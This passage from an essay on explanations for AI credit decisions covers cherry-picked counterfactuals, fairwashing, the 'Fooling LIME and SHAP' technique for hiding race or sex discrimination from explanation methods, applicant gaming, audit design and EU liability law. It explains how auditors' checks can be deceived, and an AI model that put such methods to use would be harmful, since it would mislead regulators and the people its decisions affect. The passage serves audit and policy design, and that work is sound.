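
The theory also assumes that the explanation is an honest summary, but the lender often produces it and may have reasons to prefer a misleading one.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings from adversarial ones. Engineers debugging their own model want the most informative explanation they can find, whereas a bank explaining a refusal to someone who may sue wants one that is hard to contest. Bordt and colleagues argue that most legal duties to explain apply in adversarial settings, while researchers have mostly designed explanation methods for cooperative ones.

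The bank can get the explanation it wants without lying, by choosing among true ones. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for every person in a well-known set of German credit records, which contains 20 facts about each. Suppose either £5,000 more income or a different postcode would have got an applicant approved. A bank that fears a discrimination claim will prefer to mention the income. Its notice would pass the rerun test in the bank's own policy, because the model would approve the applicant with that change. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) examines this kind of selective explanation.

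The bank can also exploit other choices, such as the comparison group. In a small demonstration by Bordt and colleagues, comparing a person with everyone instead of with that person's own group shifted almost all the credit SHAP assigned from one feature to another. The bank could also choose its model with the explanations in mind. On a set of medical records, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each. Deliberate selection is hard to prove because honest analysts face these choices too, and explanation methods often disagree without anyone cheating.

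Developers can also deliberately manipulate explanations. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that judged real people entirely by race or sex but whose LIME and SHAP explanations looked innocuous. Both methods test the model on artificial cases that often look unlike real applicants, so a dishonest developer can make the model behave differently on them.

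Fairwashing means using an explanation to make an unfair model look fair. In one version, a company explains its decisions with a second, simpler model that agrees with the real one on most cases but appears to follow acceptable rules. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), researchers have proved that fairwashing remains possible even when the real model's predictions are public, if the auditor relies on post hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model.

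### Letting the examiner run the test

Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner must be able to run the model to check whether an explanation matches it, and that an examiner who can run the model might as well ignore the explanation and test for discrimination directly.

The disagreement with Blattner and colleagues, who found explanations valuable, is mostly about what to call the test. A targeted explanation in the lending study is a test that the regulator designs and the lender has to pass. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's own tests may closely resemble an explanation method. They object to letting the party being examined choose the method and report the result.

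A regulator can remove most of that freedom in four ways:

- **It chooses the method.** This includes the settings and the comparison group. For refusal notices, it could require the smallest change on a standard scale, then recalculate a sample to see whether the lender keeps leaving out a particular factor, such as the postcode.
- **It uses its own data.** *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) notes that a company can fool auditors with a biased sample if it supplies the data that is meant to prove its fairness.
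- **It tests realistic cases.** A model can't easily behave well just for the test if the test cases look like ordinary applicants. Some should be ones the lender has never seen.
- **It runs the model that the lender actually uses.** The examiner should rescore a sample of logged decisions to confirm that the lender hasn't supplied a different model.

This still leaves the lender some discretion. Even with the source code and the training data, an examiner may be unable to show that one accurate model was a worse choice than another. Bordt and colleagues conclude that a society unwilling to trust the lender with that choice has to forbid black-box models and require simpler ones. They expected simple models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this.

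### When applicants improve and when they game the score

Applicants respond to incentives too. If a lender reveals that it considers savings, some people will save more and others will borrow from a relative to raise their balance on the day the lender checks it. Saving makes people more likely to repay, but borrowing the money only makes them look more likely to.

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) works out when a known rule will make people improve. In its model, people divide limited effort among different actions. The evaluator can't see the actions, so it scores people on the features those actions affect.

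The paper's example is a student who can study or cheat, but the same numbers work for a loan. Suppose a lender scores an applicant on two features, savings and paying bills on time, and the applicant has ten hours to raise the scores. Each hour spent on budgeting adds 2 points to both features. Each hour spent on a trick, such as borrowing money to raise the balance or getting a relative to cover the bills, adds 3 points to one feature and nothing to the other.

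| Weight on savings | Weight on bills | Score from budgeting | Score from the best trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 20 | 30 |
| 80% | 20% | 20 | 24 |
| 50% | 50% | 20 | 15 |

Tricks are the fastest way to raise either feature alone, but budgeting raises both at once, so a balanced rule makes budgeting the better choice. This holds as long as neither feature's weight is above two-thirds.

Whether any such rule exists depends on how cheaply people can replace real effort with tricks. An hour of budgeting adds 2 points to each feature. To get the same result from tricks, the applicant needs 2/3 of an hour for savings and 2/3 for bills:

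2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3 hours

Tricks take longer, so the lender can find weights that reward budgeting. If a trick added 5 points an hour, the tricks would take only 2/5 + 2/5 = 4/5 of an hour, and no weights would work. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a more complex formula wouldn't help, because if any rule that rewards better features can produce the effort the evaluator wants, a weighted sum can too. So the lender would have to use features that are harder to fake.

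Keeping the rule secret is a poor alternative, because people work out much of it from past decisions, and insiders benefit while everyone else loses out. A rule based only on facts people cannot change would prevent gaming but give them no reason to improve.

A counterfactual notice can undo the benefit of a balanced rule. An applicant who learns only that £500 more in savings would have led to approval has no reason to work on anything else, so for that person the rule works as if savings were the only factor. Applicants who need the smallest changes may also be the most tempted to game the rule. In the model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people close to the threshold choose manipulation, which takes less effort but might fail, over improvement that would work.

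Lenders can respond by looking at behaviour over a longer period. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes an extension by Harris and colleagues in which a person faces repeated assessments. Real improvements, unlike tricks, carry over to the next round, so the evaluator can encourage a wider range of good behaviour. It is therefore better for lenders to request six months of higher savings in a notice than a higher balance today.

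People can also improve their scores in ways that harm them. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention Virginia Eubanks's example of a tool that predicts risks to children partly from a family's use of public services. Parents who know this may avoid food aid or public housing for fear of a high score. Before disclosing a factor, a lender or public body should ask what people would do to change it, and drop the factor if their likely response would make them worse off.

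These theoretical results assume that people know the rule and respond to it perfectly. Real applicants often misunderstand the rule, which *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) allows for in its version of the model. The bank can check for gaming in practice by comparing borrowers who followed a notice before getting a loan with other borrowers who had the same score. If those who followed the notice default more often, the notice probably led them to game the scoring model.

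### Liability and the value of good records

A company will invest in explaining its system if being unable to explain it costs more. Ordinary liability rules may discourage this investment, because a person who claims compensation usually has to prove that the company was at fault and that the fault caused the harm. Both are harder to prove when people can find out little about the system.

In an invented example, 50 people a year sue a bank over its AI, each for £20,000. All of them can show that the bank broke a duty, such as the duty to test the system properly, but only 20 lost money because of the breach. Good records and explanations would reveal which 20, and would cost £300,000 a year. Without them, only five people manage to prove that the breach caused their loss.

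| Rule | Bank's cost with an opaque system | Bank's cost with good records |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant must prove the connection | £100,000 | £700,000 |
| The court presumes the connection unless the bank disproves it | £1,000,000 | £700,000 |

Under the ordinary rule, the bank saves £600,000 a year by keeping its decisions opaque. If the court presumes the connection, the bank instead saves £300,000 by being able to explain its decisions, and the 20 people entitled to compensation receive it.

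O'Shaughnessy explains that the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have combined a presumption of this kind with court-ordered disclosure, though claimants would still have needed to show fault and a reasonably likely connection to the harm. A power to order disclosure may be weak by itself, since a company can avoid producing damaging records by not keeping any. Combining it with the presumption would have made missing records a risk for the company.

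Under strict liability, a company pays for harm whether or not it was at fault. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, point out that the company's explanation of its decision therefore has no bearing on whether it is liable. The company has a strong reason to prevent harm, and may use explanations privately to do so, but it gains nothing in court from being able to explain its decision.

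Regulators could likewise punish lenders for bad results without examining their models, though Blattner and colleagues, in an earlier version of their paper, argue against relying on this alone. High default rates may come from a lender's recklessness or from an unexpected recession. A lender punished in both cases may protect itself by refusing every risky applicant, including many who would have repaid. Results also arrive late, so the regulator needs a way to examine the model before borrowers default.

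### The fate of the EU's directive

The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it expected to withdraw the AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that this came soon after US Vice President JD Vance criticised EU regulation of AI at a summit in Paris, though it isn't clear how much that influenced the decision. The directive also faced opposition inside the EU, where the European Parliament's internal market committee considered it premature and unnecessary. *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* (Kroet, 2025) reports that some lawmakers and governments tried and failed to save it.

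The EU still has rules on defective products, which it updated in 2024 to cover software and AI systems. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the new version into national law. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people even if it was not at fault, but it will not be liable for lost money. The new rules will therefore do little for someone who is refused a loan because of a faulty credit model.

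Incidents involving AI agents have since revived the debate. In an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for new European rules. But the Parliament's centrist parties disagree about bringing such rules back (Stanciuc 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). In the US, senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI, arguing that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

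### The objection that duties to explain produce paperwork

Companies can meet many duties to explain by producing a document, even if no one learns anything from it. Bordt and colleagues cite the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, who warn that a right to explanation could create a "transparency fallacy", in which companies appear to comply but the people affected gain nothing.

US legislators hoped that requiring lenders to give reasons in credit notices would discourage discrimination. O'Shaughnessy cites an officer of one lender who has argued that the requirement does hold developers to account, because they have to ask themselves whether they would be comfortable telling the world what they put in a model. Other analysts reply that the notices are rarely clear or useful to the people who receive them. Both could be right, since a notice that doesn't help applicants may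 still discourage a lender from using a factor it would be embarrassed to name. But this works only if the lender must name the factors that really mattered. A lender that can choose among many true explanations can leave out the embarrassing factor.

Liability would face a similar problem because, as O'Shaughnessy points out, there are no widely accepted standards for using explanation methods during development. An expert witness would therefore struggle to show that a developer had been careless, even if it used no explanation methods at all. Until such standards exist, courts may have little to judge by except how much documentation a company kept, and companies will respond by keeping more.

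Explanations also take time that people could spend on something else. Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest that society demands explanations mainly when a decision affects someone else, when something can still be done about a mistake, and when there is reason to suspect one. US discrimination law applies the last condition in areas such as employment and housing. If statistics show that a company's decisions disproportionately exclude one race or sex, the company has to justify those decisions.

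A regulator could adopt the same approach for credit models. It would run its own test on every lender's model and demand a full explanation only from lenders whose models showed a large unexplained gap. Most lenders would then have less to write, and those that couldn't justify the gap would have to change their model.
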